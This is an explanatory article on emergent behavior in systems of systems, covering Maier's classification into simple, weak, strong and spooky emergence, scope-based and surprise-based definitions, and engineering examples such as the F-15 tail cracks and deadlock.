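# Kinds of emergent behavior in systems of systems, and which of them can be predicted

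## What is a system of systems, and when is its behavior called emergent?

A system of systems is a set of systems that different owners run and manage independently and that together do something none does alone. Engineers call each member a constituent system. The Internet is the standard example. Each of its networks is useful to its own owner, and together they carry a message between any two computers connected to them. Other examples are air traffic management and the combined air defense of several armed services.

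Emergent behavior is behavior of the whole that no part shows in isolation and that depends on how the parts interact. Some of it is the reason for joining the systems, and some is unwelcome, like the congestion that can spread across a computer network until little data gets through. Engineers want to know beforehand which they will get, so they have sorted emergent behavior into kinds (simple, weak, strong and several others), largely by how far analysis or simulation can reveal it in advance.

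### Independence as the test

Read literally, "system of systems" covers almost everything. A personal computer consists of a processor, a disk drive and a monitor, and each of those is a system too. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, used this example to argue that the term needs a test, and that a test is worth having only if whatever passes it calls for a different kind of design. Engineers usually credit Maier with five characteristics, which Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, set out as follows:

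- Operational independence: each constituent system can still do useful work if the whole comes apart.
- Managerial independence: each constituent system generally does run on its own, under owners who acquired it separately and keep it going for their own purposes.
- Geographic distribution: the constituents often lie far apart, so they exchange information rather than large amounts of matter or energy.
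- Emergent behavior: the whole performs functions that reside in no constituent, and these functions are the main reason for building it.
- Evolutionary development: the whole is never finished, and its functions come and go as experience with it grows.

Sage and Cuppan count anything with all or most of the five characteristics as a system of systems. Maier's rule is stricter and requires both operational and managerial independence, whatever else is present. The two rules can give different results for the same system. A national telephone network run by one company spreads over a continent, grows for decades and does things no exchange does alone, so it has three of the five characteristics. That is enough for Sage and Cuppan, but the network fails Maier's test because one management controls all of it.

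Maier rejected both distance and complexity as defining criteria. An air defense network under one command and one purchasing authority poses the same design problem on a single warship as it does across hundreds of square miles. The problem changes if separate services buy and run the same radars, missile batteries and command posts, whatever the distance between them. Complexity also fails as a criterion, because a missile has intricate parts, but nobody operates its motor for a purpose separate from the missile's.

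The builders of a missile can order a change to any part of it, but the designers of a system of systems mostly can't, because its constituents are independent. They work instead on the interfaces, which are the standards the constituents use to communicate, and on making participation worthwhile for each owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, writes the Internet's standards but has no power to enforce them. Maier's example of a mismatch was the International Space Station, then under construction. Several national agencies were building the components, and the integrating organization had limited influence over them. Yet the components could do little on their own, and the station could not stay in orbit without one particular Russian component. The station had much of the managerial independence of a system of systems but almost none of the operational independence, and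 Maier counted that mismatch among the sources of its problems.

Independence also comes in degrees. Maier called a system of systems directed if a central manager runs it for set purposes, collaborative if its members agree on purposes but nobody can compel them, and virtual if it has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), adds an intermediate type, the "acknowledged" system, which has a designated manager but whose constituents keep their own funding and objectives. Maier warned that planners who mistake a virtual system for a collaborative one may meet very unexpected behavior. For example, the builders of the World Wide Web meant it for exchanging research data, but by 1998 people were using it for commerce, politics and crime.

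All this makes prediction harder. According to the engineering researcher Rhodes, the parts of an aircraft stay fairly stable and engineers understand their relations reasonably well, so they can to some extent foresee emergent behavior and design for it. But the constituents of a system of systems change on their owners' schedules. According to SEBoK, an engineer may therefore understand every constituent and still meet unexpected behavior in the whole. Testing the whole after each change costs too much, and often nobody has the authority or the budget to do it. Sometimes the only good measurements come from live operation.

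### A vehicle's weight and a traffic jam

In 1875, the philosopher George Lewes distinguished the emergent properties of a whole from its resultant ones. A resultant is a sum or a difference of its components and is traceable to them. An emergent arises from the parts acting together and does not reduce to their sum.

A vehicle's weight is a resultant property. *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* (Axelsson, 2022) uses it as a simple example because it stays the same however the parts are arranged. A traffic jam, by contrast, depends on how the cars are spaced and how they move. A few hundred cars on a busy road flow when they are evenly spaced and moving at one speed. If the same cars are bunched together and one driver brakes, the drivers behind may brake harder in turn until a whole stretch of road stands still. Inspecting a single car on an empty road would not reveal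 the jam.

A rough test is therefore to rearrange the parts and see whether the property survives. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, explains why this works. Addition gives the same total in any order, so sums and plain averages don't depend on how the parts are organized. Emergent properties need a nonlinear relation among the parts, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. The parts must also affect one another. Adding up many independent quantities can produce a bell curve, but Ryan does not count the curve as emergent because nothing organizes the quantities.

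The test is awkward for properties that depend on how the parts are arranged but are still easy to calculate. Moving the engine shifts a car's center of gravity, for example, but the center of gravity is just a weighted average of the parts' positions. SEBoK's article *Emergence* (Adcock, Jackson and colleagues) lists it among the outcomes with a simple mapping to the parts.

Philosophers describe emergence by two features, dependence on the parts and autonomy from any one arrangement of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties* illustrates both with a tornado. At any moment a tornado depends entirely on the dust, debris and other matter in it. But it would still be the same tornado with different dust, and people can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing particle physics. In Axelsson's engineering terms, dependence means that the behavior of the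 whole cannot change unless something changes among the elements. Autonomy means that many arrangements of elements can produce the same behavior, so an engineer can add, remove or swap some elements without losing it. A traffic jam has both features, since it depends on the cars in it but can last an hour while cars leave at the front and others join at the back.

Autonomy alone doesn't set emergent properties apart, because a weight of 1,500 kilograms is also compatible with countless arrangements of the parts. The parts weigh the same in every arrangement, whereas a jam occurs only when the cars are in any of a certain range of arrangements.

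Some researchers still doubt that a system's behavior can be autonomous, because they don't see what could explain it other than the system's elements and their arrangement. Axelsson also reports the view that "emergent" is a placeholder for a missing explanation and will drop out of use as science advances. That may be right about some uses of the word, but it doesn't rule out autonomy in the sense that many arrangements of elements can produce the same behavior. Traffic engineers can explain how drivers' reactions produce a jam, and the jam still continues after any particular car leaves.

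### Where the observer draws the boundary

Both marks can be applied only after somebody has settled what the whole is. Systems theorists traditionally handled this with levels, such as cell, organ and organism, and said that a property emerges at one level if it has no meaning at the level below. Ryan objected that this account is circular, because theorists identify the levels by their emergent properties and then use the levels to explain those properties.

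Ryan replaces the idea of a level with two concepts that it conflates, scope and resolution. Scope is the set of components and the stretch of time inside the boundary an observer draws. Resolution is how fine the distinctions in the observer's description are. In a photograph of a city, scope is how much of the city is in the frame, and resolution is how sharp the picture is.

Ryan gives a short proof that changing only the resolution of a description can't produce a new property. Let μ be the detailed description, M the coarse one, and C the rule that turns μ into M, so that M = C(μ). If a test finds a property in M, the property was already in μ, because one can apply C to μ and run the same test on the result. Finding C may be extremely hard, and in the worst case no computer could do it, but Ryan treats that as a limitation of the observer.

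Widening the scope can reveal an emergent property. By Ryan's definition, a property is emergent for a set of components if the whole set has it and no smaller subset does, when both are described in equal detail. The example is a Möbius strip, made by giving a band of triangles a single twist and joining the ends. The strip has only one side, but removing any triangle opens the band and leaves a two-sided strip, so no smaller subset of the triangles is one-sided. This holds however small the triangles are, because the Euler characteristic is 0 for the Möbius strip and at least 1 for what remains after the cut. One-sidedness therefore depends on the scope, which must include the full loop.

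Another of Ryan's examples, a method of sharing a secret, matters more for prediction. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The line's slope is chosen at random, and each person gets one point on the line. Someone with a single point knows nothing about the secret, because every crossing height remains possible (the real scheme does its arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which makes them all equally likely). Two people who combine their points can draw the line and find the secret. The secret is emergent at a scope of two shares, and the designer of the scheme predicted it perfectly. So a property can be absent from every part and still not surprise the person who put the parts together. Ryan makes the same point about clocks, radios and aeroplanes, which engineers design for specific and predictable emergent properties.

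Ryan points out that opening a door is something a key and lock do together, although people usually attribute it to the key alone. An observer who studies only the key has too narrow a scope to find this behavior. The same mistake is common in systems of systems. Each owner tests one constituent and finds nothing wrong, then hears that it "misbehaves" once someone connects it to the others.

The definition is easier to apply in mathematics than to real systems such as road traffic. Ryan concedes that an observer who divides a system into the wrong components may assign a property too wide a scope, and that nobody can check every possible division. Many real properties also lack a sharp threshold. Two cars behind a slow tractor are not a jam and two hundred stationary cars are, but there is no exact number of cars at which a jam begins. For such cases Ryan settles for a scope below which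 the property is absent and another above which it is present with as much confidence as one likes.

### Possible, how often, and when

Predicting a behavior can mean predicting whether it is possible, how often it will occur, or when it will occur. Engineers may be able to do one of these but not another. A forecaster knows that a certain valley can have a blizzard in January, and can estimate from records how many winters bring one, but cannot predict the date until shortly beforehand. A commuter can predict when tomorrow's rush-hour jam will occur without any theory of how jams form.

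In a system of systems, there are different obstacles to finding out whether a behavior is possible, how often it will occur, and when. Somebody has to think of a behavior or come across it before asking whether it is possible, and SEBoK notes that testing every logical path through the combined functions of several large systems would take a lot of time and money. Frequency is usually estimated from past counts, but if the owners keep altering the constituent systems, those counts describe an earlier version of the whole. Timing can depend on details that nobody measures.

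Calling a behavior unpredictable can have a strong or a weak meaning. The strong meaning is that no one could predict it even in principle. *Emergent Properties* recounts the classic version, given by the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1925, in which the characteristic properties of the whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. The weak meaning is that no one did predict the behavior in practice, because they lacked the data, the computing power, the time or the idea. Adcock and colleagues put the weather between the two. It is predictable in theory, but in practice it can be predicted only with limited accuracy, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting data grow.

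Ryan argues for the strong meaning in one special case, the first appearance of a property anywhere. Adding up known properties never yields a new emergent one, so a theory that predicts it must extrapolate nonlinearly from past observations. Several nonlinear extrapolations will fit the same observations, and only an experiment can decide between them, by which time the property has already appeared. Ryan concludes that no model or simulation can predict a first appearance with certainty. This conclusion depends largely on requiring certainty, because past observations never single out one theory, linear or not. Aircraft designers still rely on nonlinear equations of airflow for wings of a new shape. The argument shows that such predictions have to be checked, but leaves open how often they will be right.

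Engineers with a deadline tend to blur the two meanings on purpose. Axelsson advises treating a behavior as if it were underivable whenever the simulation would take too long or nobody can measure the state of all the parts, and modeling the whole directly instead, using the relationships among its large-scale properties. This is sound advice for running a project, but an accident report needs to keep the two meanings separate, because a behavior that nobody could have predicted leads to very different recommendations from one that could have been predicted if someone had run the calculation.

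## What kinds of emergence do systems engineers distinguish?

Maier sorted emergent behavior into simple, weak, strong and spooky kinds in *The Role of Modeling and Simulation in System of Systems Development*, a chapter of *Modeling and Simulation Support for System of Systems Engineering Applications* (Rainey and Tolk, 2015). The kinds differ in how detailed a model must be to reproduce the behavior and how reliably it does so. A reduced model leaves out most of the system's detail, and engineers can often work through it on paper. A simulation includes the parts and their interactions, and a computer steps through what they do together. The definitions below use Mittal and Risco-Martín's wording from *Simulation-based Complex Adaptive Systems*.

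| Kind | Reduced model | Simulation of the whole | Consistent with the known properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Predicts it | Reproduces it | Yes |
| Weak | Misses it | Reproduces it readily and consistently | Yes |
| Strong | Misses it | Reproduces it inconsistently, and nobody can justify why it appears | Yes |
| Spooky | Misses it | Never reproduces it, even if the model is as complex as the system | No |

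Prediction appears only in the definition of simple emergence. The other definitions are about reproducing a behavior, which engineers can attempt only once they know what to look for. For example, they could class a past blackout as weak emergence because a simulation now reproduces it every time, even if nobody thought to run that simulation beforehand.

The right-hand column is a separate test, and the two tests can give different results. A behavior might fit everything engineers know about the parts but never appear in a simulation, perhaps because they haven't run it for long enough. The table has no row for that case.

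Engineers usually design a system by splitting it into parts, analyzing each part and combining the results. According to Reymondet's 2016 MIT thesis, *A framework for sense-making of complex sociotechnical systems*, this method becomes less effective for deducing the behavior of the whole as emergence goes from simple towards spooky. Reymondet recommends experimenting on such systems instead of prescribing their behavior in advance.

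### Simple and weak emergence

*Designing Emergence in Systems of Systems Using Information Streams* (Hochmann and Reich, 2023) gives the rate at which a computer network transfers data as an example of simple emergence. On a quiet network, a very simplified model is enough to predict the rate. If data must cross three links in a row, with capacities of 1,000, 100 and 10 megabits per second, they will arrive at no more than 10 megabits per second. The same links side by side could carry up to 1,110, so the rate depends on how the links are arranged, whereas a resultant property such as weight does not depend on arrangement.

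Aircraft have simple emergent properties too. Adcock and colleagues give the example of controlled flight, which needs the wings, propulsion and control system, and the right connections between them. In the presentation *Dealing with Emergence in Model Based Engineering*, Holt (2024), an engineer at Boeing, notes that designers can predict much of an aircraft's performance by analysis. Simple emergence is the most convenient kind for a system of systems, since engineers can redo a short calculation whenever an owner changes a constituent.

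The slowest-link calculation stops working when the network is congested. Routers then hold data in queues and computers resend data that appears to be lost, so the transfer rate depends on the timing of all the traffic on the network. The transfer rate can therefore be simple emergence under some conditions and a kind that is harder to predict under others.

Predicting weak emergence requires a full simulation. Hochmann and Reich's examples are the air quality and the quality of life in a growing city, where neighboring systems affect one another and a model has to contain all of them. Quality of life is partly a matter of judgment, so it's unclear what a simulation would have to reproduce. A clearer example comes from Hochmann and Reich's literature review. In a 2019 study, Ceccarelli and colleagues went through scenarios of how a power grid might evolve, looked for threats that could shut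 it down, and used the results to design countermeasures.

The philosopher Mark Bedau had already defined weak emergence in much the same way, as behavior that one can derive from the parts only by simulating them. An engineer can therefore predict such behavior, but must build the simulation, run it, and rerun it after each change to a constituent.

A simulation can also give consistent results that are wrong. Engineers often simulate a system of systems by joining several simulators, each written for one kind of component. Mittal and Risco-Martín warn that the combined program may process events out of order and so generate behavior that the real system doesn't have. If one of the simulators is proprietary, engineers may be unable to inspect its code to find out where the behavior came from.

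### Strong emergence

Hochmann and Reich illustrate strong emergence with an economic boom. People can identify in hindsight what contributed to a boom, and it is consistent with what they know of firms and banks, but Hochmann and Reich say no simulation models it correctly. They treat economic contractions the same way, as cases where the failures of several constituents happen to combine and shrink the whole financial system.

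Neither example comes from engineering. Holt's best engineering candidate is the F-15 fighter, whose vertical tails developed fatigue cracks soon after it entered service. The aircraft had more thrust for its weight than earlier fighters and could fly with its nose raised at a steeper angle to the airflow. At those angles, vortices struck the tails and loaded them far more heavily than the designers had expected.

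Holt counts the F-15 cracks as strong emergence because nobody expected them and, in Holt's view, nobody could have predicted them by analysis. SEBoK uses the term this way, but Maier classifies emergence by what a simulation can reproduce. Vortices that shake a tail fit the known physics, so the cracks would be weak emergence on Maier's scale if a simulation of steep flight reproduced the loads every time. Holt warns that, in hindsight, people nearly always blame strong emergence on too little detail or skill, and that they are rarely right. But Holt also reports that the designers assumed the F-15 would operate much as earlier aircraft had. Even a good simulation will miss the vortices if it covers the wrong flying conditions.

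Strong emergence can become weak. Mittal and Risco-Martín describe how this can happen when a series of randomized simulation runs produces an unfamiliar behavior. Experts on the system check whether the behavior is consistent with the known properties. If it is, modelers add it to the model as a new behavior. The simulation then reproduces it consistently, which makes it weak, so the classification depends on when it is made. Learning about a behavior doesn't always make it weak, though. Economists have studied booms for a long time and, if Hochmann and Reich are right, still can't simulate them correctly.

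In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022), the biologist Thomas Schmickl doubts that anyone can draw the line between weak and strong emergence. According to him, models that start from the parts can fail to predict the behavior of the whole. Models that use only population averages predict it easily, but only after someone has fitted them to simulation results. He attributes this to pattern formation, which researchers usually class as weak emergence, and suggests that weak and strong phenomena can belong to the same feedback loop. This is less of a problem for Maier's scale, because the simulation supplied the data for the fit and so evidently produced the behavior. If it does so consistently, the behavior is weak, even if nobody can write an equation that leads from the parts to the whole.

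### What the research covers

Hochmann and Reich searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science to find out what engineers can do with each kind. The word "emergence" alone returned 322,401 results on Scopus, most of them from unrelated fields, so they required "system of systems" or its plural in the title, abstract or keywords, and "emergence" or "emergent" in the keywords. This left 35 articles, and a search for "guided emergence" added six. They discarded 17 of these 41 results because they were not in English or had nothing to do with emergent properties. After reading the other 24 closely, they dropped six more as irrelevant and one as a duplicate, which left 17 articles.

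They labeled eight of the 17 articles as dealing with weak emergence, three with simple emergence and three with both. Two more dealt with both weak and strong emergence. One was about attacks that spread through the systems of smart buildings, and the other was about the reliability of telecommunications networks. They labeled the last article "general". So 14 of the 17 dealt only with simple or weak emergence, and none dealt with strong emergence alone or with spooky emergence.

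These numbers show what engineers have published about, but they are weak evidence of how common each kind is in real systems. Engineers have tools for simple and weak emergence, so those are the kinds they can write papers on. The search would also have missed a study of blackouts without the word "emergence" in its keywords. Hochmann and Reich don't explain how they chose each article's label.

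They contradict themselves on strong emergence. They define it as "not reproducible in simulations", and in the next sentence as "unpredictable and inconsistent in simulation". Yet in a table of what engineers can do with each kind, they state that engineers can detect strong emergence and recreate it by simulation, citing Maier's chapter. According to the same table, engineers lack a tool for enhancing or designing strong emergence.

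Mittal and Risco-Martín's wording, that simulation reproduces the behavior inconsistently, removes most of the conflict. Engineers can recreate the behavior in some runs, but they can't rely on the simulation to produce it when the real system would.

"Inconsistently" needs some care, because a behavior that appears in only some simulation runs can still have a predictable frequency. Suppose engineers simulate a power grid 1,000 times with random faults, and a blackout spreads across the region in 12 of the runs. If another 1,000 runs give 11, and the number hardly changes when they vary the details of the model, they have a stable estimate of how often such blackouts occur, though not of when the next one will come. But if the number jumps from 12 to 300 when they replace one plausible rule for disconnecting customers with another, and nobody knows which rule the operators will follow, the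 engineers know little more than that a blackout is possible.

It makes sense to reserve "strong" for the unstable case. Otherwise any simulation with a random element would produce strong emergence, even one of people queuing in a bank. Mittal and Risco-Martín's requirement that nobody can justify the behavior's appearance supports this usage. But they leave the question open, because their diagram puts simple and weak emergence in a deterministic region and the growing complexity beyond them in a random one.

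Hochmann and Reich also cite a 2011 study by McKay and colleagues, about wireless technology on a navy ship, for the claim that simulation can recreate strong emergence. On any reading, this is inconsistent with their own list of 17 articles, where they labeled that study as showing simple and weak emergence.

Hochmann and Reich then tried to design a strongly emergent property themselves, in an agent-based simulation, which runs each part by its own rules and records what the whole does. They simulated 100 citizens, two of them sick with a disease like COVID-19, moving between homes and workplaces for 500 hours. Sick citizens could infect anyone in the same place. Under the basic rule, citizens quarantined if they were near someone sick. The alternative rules also quarantined anyone who shared a home with at least 10 others, or a workplace with at least 20.

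They ran each version ten times and compared the averages. The number of sick citizens reached 14 under the basic rule and 8 under either alternative, or 43 percent fewer (their abstract gives 47). Total working hours were 8,800 under the basic rule, 9,200 under the workplace rule and 8,200 under the home rule. They ran no statistical tests because ten runs were too few.

They were designing the community's resilience to disease, which they called strong because it has a "top-down effect": widespread sickness restricts what each citizen can do. This is a different meaning of "strong", and it matches a definition by Szabo and Birdsey that *EB-DEVS* (2020), a paper on a simulation framework, also uses. On that definition, emergence is weak if the parts' interactions produce the behavior of the whole, and strong if the whole then acts back on the parts. A simulation can reproduce such feedback.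 Comparing quarantine rules by their average results makes sense only if the simulation gives fairly stable averages, and in that case the resilience is weak emergence on Maier's scale. The experiment suggests that giving citizens more information can change the outcome in a small model, but it isn't evidence that engineers can design behavior that simulations fail to reproduce reliably.

### Why spooky emergence has no accepted engineering example

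Hochmann and Reich's examples of spooky emergence are human cognition and human culture. Neither is an engineered system, and it's doubtful that either meets the definition. Nobody has derived a thought or a custom from the properties of nerve cells, but that doesn't make thoughts and customs inconsistent with those properties.

A machine would also have trouble meeting the definition. To show that a behavior is spooky, engineers would need a model as complex as the real system. If a simpler model failed to reproduce the behavior, the cause could be whatever it left out. Holt, making a different point about overly detailed models, quotes Lewis Carroll's story of a nation that made a full-scale map of itself but used the country instead, because farmers objected that the map would block the sunlight.

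Even with such a model, engineers would be unlikely to call a behavior "spooky". If two linked radars tracked an aircraft well beyond the range that their specifications allow, even with both signals combined, the engineers would suspect a wrong specification, an undocumented feature or unusual weather. If they found the cause, they would correct their description of the radars or the atmosphere, and the behavior would then be consistent with it. If they didn't, they would treat the observation as unexplained and keep looking.

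A behavior could stay spooky only if it didn't follow even from a complete and correct description of the parts. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, has a category for behavior that people cannot deduce from the elements even in principle, which it calls "strong", as many philosophers do. Its slides on emergence include the question "does this even exist at all?" Bedau, quoted in *EB-DEVS*, thought that this kind of strong emergence "starts where scientific explanation ends". Hochmann and Reich rate detecting or simulating spooky emergence as "improbable", and enhancing or designing it as impossible by definition. When a behavior seems to belong in this category, the label is of little use to an engineer except as a reason to recheck what everyone believes about the parts.

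## Is surprise a kind of emergence or a fact about the observer?

Maier's four kinds depend on what a model can reproduce, not on whether anybody expected the behavior. But engineers worry most about behavior they did not expect, and some have made unexpectedness part of the definition of emergence. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) defines emergent behavior as behavior that is unexpected or that nobody can predict from knowledge of the constituent systems. Under this definition, behavior is unexpected if the developers did not design it in or know about it beforehand, or if it surprises them or the users.

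This fits badly with Maier's account of a system of systems, in which emergent functions are the main reason for joining the parts. Suppose two armed services link their radars so that each can see aircraft only the other's radar detects, and the link works as planned. Maier would call the shared picture emergent, but the Department's definition excludes it because the engineers intended and predicted it.

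### White's case for the unexpected

White, an engineer at the research organization MITRE, went further in *On Interpreting Scale (or View) and Emergence in Complex Systems Engineering*, defining emergence as something unexpected in an entity's collective behavior that no subset of its parts accounts for, and that is present in one "view" and absent from another. A view combines how much an observer takes in, how finely they distinguish details, what they attend to, and over what stretch of time.

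White makes this restriction to emphasize that complex projects need management that can adapt, and thinks that behavior engineers intended, knew about or can explain afterwards deserves no special label. Ryan's Möbius strip and an orchestra's symphony don't qualify, because nobody finds them unexpected. Neither does human cognition, which White concedes may be hard to explain, because its existence no longer surprises anyone. White gives the highest rank to surprises that persist despite the observer's best efforts to understand them.

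White also rejects Ryan's conclusion that emergence depends only on scope. A biologist who turns up the magnification may see a previously unknown pattern in a cell without widening the scope, and White counts this discovery as emergence. Ryan's proof allows for such a discovery, but on Ryan's account the pattern was in the cell all along.

According to White, engineers can predict that a complex system will show some emergent behavior but can't specify which. If "emergent" means unexpected, it is true by definition that they can't specify which, because a behavior specified in advance wouldn't count as emergent. That part of White's claim is therefore no evidence about how much engineers could foresee if they tried.

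### The emergence test

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, tried to turn surprise into a criterion that researchers could apply consistently. Artificial life is a field whose researchers build lifelike systems from software, robots or chemicals, and the three thought that their colleagues too readily called an odd result emergent and stopped looking for its cause. They took Turing's test for machine intelligence as their model, in which a human judge's verdict settles the matter. Their own test has three conditions. A simulated insect known as Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white cells, meets all of them:

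1. **Design.** The designer describes the local interactions in one language, L1. The ant moves forward one cell. If the cell is white, the ant paints it black and turns right, and if it is black, the ant paints it white and turns left. Then it repeats this.
2. **Observation.** The observer knows the design completely, but describes what the running system does over a long time in another language, L2. On a blank grid, the ant wanders about for roughly 10,000 moves and leaves an untidy patch. Then it starts to build a "highway", a strip of fixed width that repeats the same pattern and extends in one direction indefinitely.
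3. **Surprise.** The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer. The rules contain no strip and no preferred direction, and someone who knows them by heart still doesn't see the highway coming.

Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and colleagues consider how hard it is for the observer to connect the two descriptions. They conclude that wall following is not emergent in a robot that has one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls. Luc Steels had called it emergent because the robot never senses whether it is keeping an equal distance from the wall, but anyone who knows the two routines can readily work out the result.

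Ronald and Sipper (2000), in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, distinguish three grades of surprise. They illustrate the lowest, "unsurprise", with an engineer who lays out a motel from prefabricated rooms. The client specifies the number of rooms and the cost, the engineer specifies units and corridors, and established theory connects the two specifications.

Next they imagine the engineer training a neural network to recognize the faces of known troublemakers at the door of city hall. In the laboratory, the network recognizes 98.5 percent of faces. They call this "unsurprising surprise" because nobody can explain it in terms of the network's connection strengths, but engineers use such networks routinely and expect them to work. On its first day at city hall, the network recognizes only 2.3 percent. The engineer discovers that the lighting is different, but can't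 trace the failure to particular connections and can only retrain the network on site.

"Surprising surprise" is Ronald and Sipper's grade for outcomes that take people completely aback, and they say it is almost always nasty in engineering. Their examples are a neural network's low performance and a bridge's collapse. So the scanner gets one grade in the laboratory and another at city hall, with the same connections in both places. The grades differ because the engineer's expectations covered the conditions in only one of them.

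They suggest applying the test before a product goes on sale. If a component passes, the company should strictly review how it tested the product, because no theory gives the limits within which the component works. In one of their cases, which resembles a system of systems, a program that distributes work among web servers may work well but degrade abruptly when the servers are saturated.

The test is harder to apply to a real system of systems because it needs an observer who knows the whole design, and usually nobody does. Suppose one owner updates a radar's software without telling the others, and the combined picture goes wrong. The others are surprised because they didn't know about the update, whereas the ant's highway surprises even people who have all the facts.

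### Surprise wears off

In 1987, simulated birds that followed three rules (keep clear of your neighbors, match their heading, stay near them) formed a flock that parted around obstacles and joined up again. Ronald and colleagues report that people considered this a clear case of emergence at the time. The rules and the flocks have not changed since, but Ronald and colleagues add that one could now maintain that the flocking fails their test, because the technique became common in computer graphics and the surprise wore off. INCOSE's slides summarize this effect as "Surprise first time, but hardly second".

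Damper argued in *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction* that surprise "is in the eye of the beholder", and supported this with an example about word frequencies. In many languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common. George Zipf, who discovered this pattern, was so surprised that he imagined an intelligent principle of least effort behind it. Benoit Mandelbrot later showed that random typing produces the same pattern, and in 1992 Wentian Li proved this using only elementary probability.

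Li explains with a short calculation a pattern that Zipf found deep. If someone hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, each additional letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer. Each additional letter also makes the number of possible words 26 times larger, which raises their ranks about 26-fold. Frequency therefore falls almost exactly as fast as rank rises.

John Holland, a pioneer in the study of complex adaptive systems, made a different objection. He told Damper that John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine "nicely refutes" the use of surprise in a definition of emergence. Von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could follow a coded description to build a copy of itself, then copy the description so that the new machine could do the same. None of its components can reproduce, and von Neumann planned every step. Holland considers it a great example of emergence even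 though people now understand it in detail.

White quotes Holland's remark and answers only that turning surprise into wonder isn't a bad thing. A defender of White's definition could accept that the machine isn't emergent, but then it would be emergent for a visitor who had never seen the plans and not for von Neumann, although both saw the same parts doing the same thing.

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues wanted a definition of emergence that depends on the system and not on what the observer knows. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if it is of a new kind compared with what the parts show in isolation, meaning that explaining it takes concepts that don't apply to the isolated parts.

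Kopetz and colleagues give deadlock as an example. Suppose one program that sells seats locks the payment record and then the seat, while another locks the seat and then the payment record. If each takes its first lock before the other takes its second, both wait forever. Neither program gets stuck when only copies of itself are running, so stopping forever is a new kind of behavior. Deadlock baffled programmers until about 1970, and computing students now learn how to deal with it. Kopetz and colleagues count it as emergent both then and now, but by White's definition it would no longer be emergent.

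Even under this definition, the observer chooses how often to look. In Conway's Game of Life, fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on or off in each round, and a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Kopetz and colleagues point out that the movement is clear to someone who looks only after every four rounds. Anyone who looks that often will see the same glider, whatever they knew beforehand, but when two people watch the same rounds, only one of them may be surprised.

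Kopetz and colleagues treat expectation as a separate question from emergence. Once a behavior counts as emergent, they ask whether the designers expected it and whether it does good or harm. Designers should try to anticipate harmful behavior, as they did with deadlock. Since some harmful behavior will stay unexpected, the group also proposes that an independent monitor watch any safety-critical system for departures from its intended state.

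### Why engineers may want the observer anyway

Axelsson accepts that surprise is subjective but still wants an account of emergence to include observers. Engineering always has observers, because stakeholders set a system's purpose and only the effects they observe matter to its success. Axelsson draws here on *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997), which treated emergence as a matter of detection and made the observer's role explicit.

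Including the observer settles some old puzzles, such as how hard a behavior is to derive, which then depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. A part of the system can also be an observer. Drivers who learn of a jam from a route-guidance service choose other roads, so the jam affects cars that might have joined it. In practice, staff from different disciplines notice different things, and a company that records what happened in earlier projects will have fewer surprises. Axelsson warns that such experience can also create false certainty when a new system differs from the old ones.

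The reply shows that expectations are worth tracking, as Kopetz and colleagues also believe, but not that they belong in the definition of emergence. In Axelsson's account, emergence grows weaker as the observer learns, so a statement about its strength means little unless it specifies the observer and the date. The operators may not expect an accident on the day it happens, even though the manufacturer expected it a year earlier. Ronald and colleagues mention a useful precaution, which is to write down one's expectations before watching the system run.

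### Missing data and underivable properties

SEBoK calls unexpected emergence "strong", but Adcock and colleagues also report a finer distinction from Charles François's encyclopedia of systems and cybernetics. Some properties are unexpected because the observer has an "incomplete data set", while others are "not derivable a priori from the behavior of the parts".

This is largely the difference between unpredictable in practice and unpredictable in principle. A property of the missing-data sort follows from facts about the parts and their connections, so analysis can help. For example, even before anyone understood deadlock, someone could have found the danger by comparing the two programs' instructions and seeing that they took the locks in opposite orders. Where a comparison on paper isn't enough, Adcock and colleagues recommend iteration, in which engineers simulate or build the system,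 observe what it does, change the design and repeat.

More analysis would not help predict an underivable property, because analysis only draws out what the data about the parts contain. People could still learn to expect the property by watching whole systems. Adcock and colleagues give consciousness as an example of such a property, yet nobody is surprised to meet a conscious person. Experience can therefore remove the surprise whether the property is underivable or data were missing, but analysis can remove it beforehand only where data were missing.

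An engineer can't tell from surprise alone which case they are facing. Damper retells a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about two boxes joined by a wire. Pressing one button on the first box always lights a red lamp on the second, and pressing another always lights a green one, although the wire carries a different string of bits each time. After long study, some scientists are tempted to call the pattern emergent because it seems unpredictable in principle from the strings. Then they learn that the first box sends a statement, true or false depending on the button, and the second checks it against its own store of facts. Anyone who had known what was inside the boxes could have derived the color of the lamp.

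An engineer surprised by a system's behavior has good reason to look for missing data before concluding that the behavior cannot be derived. The search may still fail, for instance because a component's code is secret. Adcock and colleagues think the best data on a new type of system come from building several, running them in different environments and recording what happens. That is difficult for many systems of systems. There is only one Internet, for example, and a country usually has only one air traffic system.

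## Do the other classifications sort behavior the same way?

Maier sorts emergent behavior by what a model can reproduce, but other authors use "weak" and "strong" for differences in what people expected, in how the parts affect one another, or in whether anyone could derive the behavior. A behavior can therefore be weak in one classification and strong in another, so an engineer who reads that a failure was "strong emergence" has to find out which classification the term comes from.

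### What the designers expected

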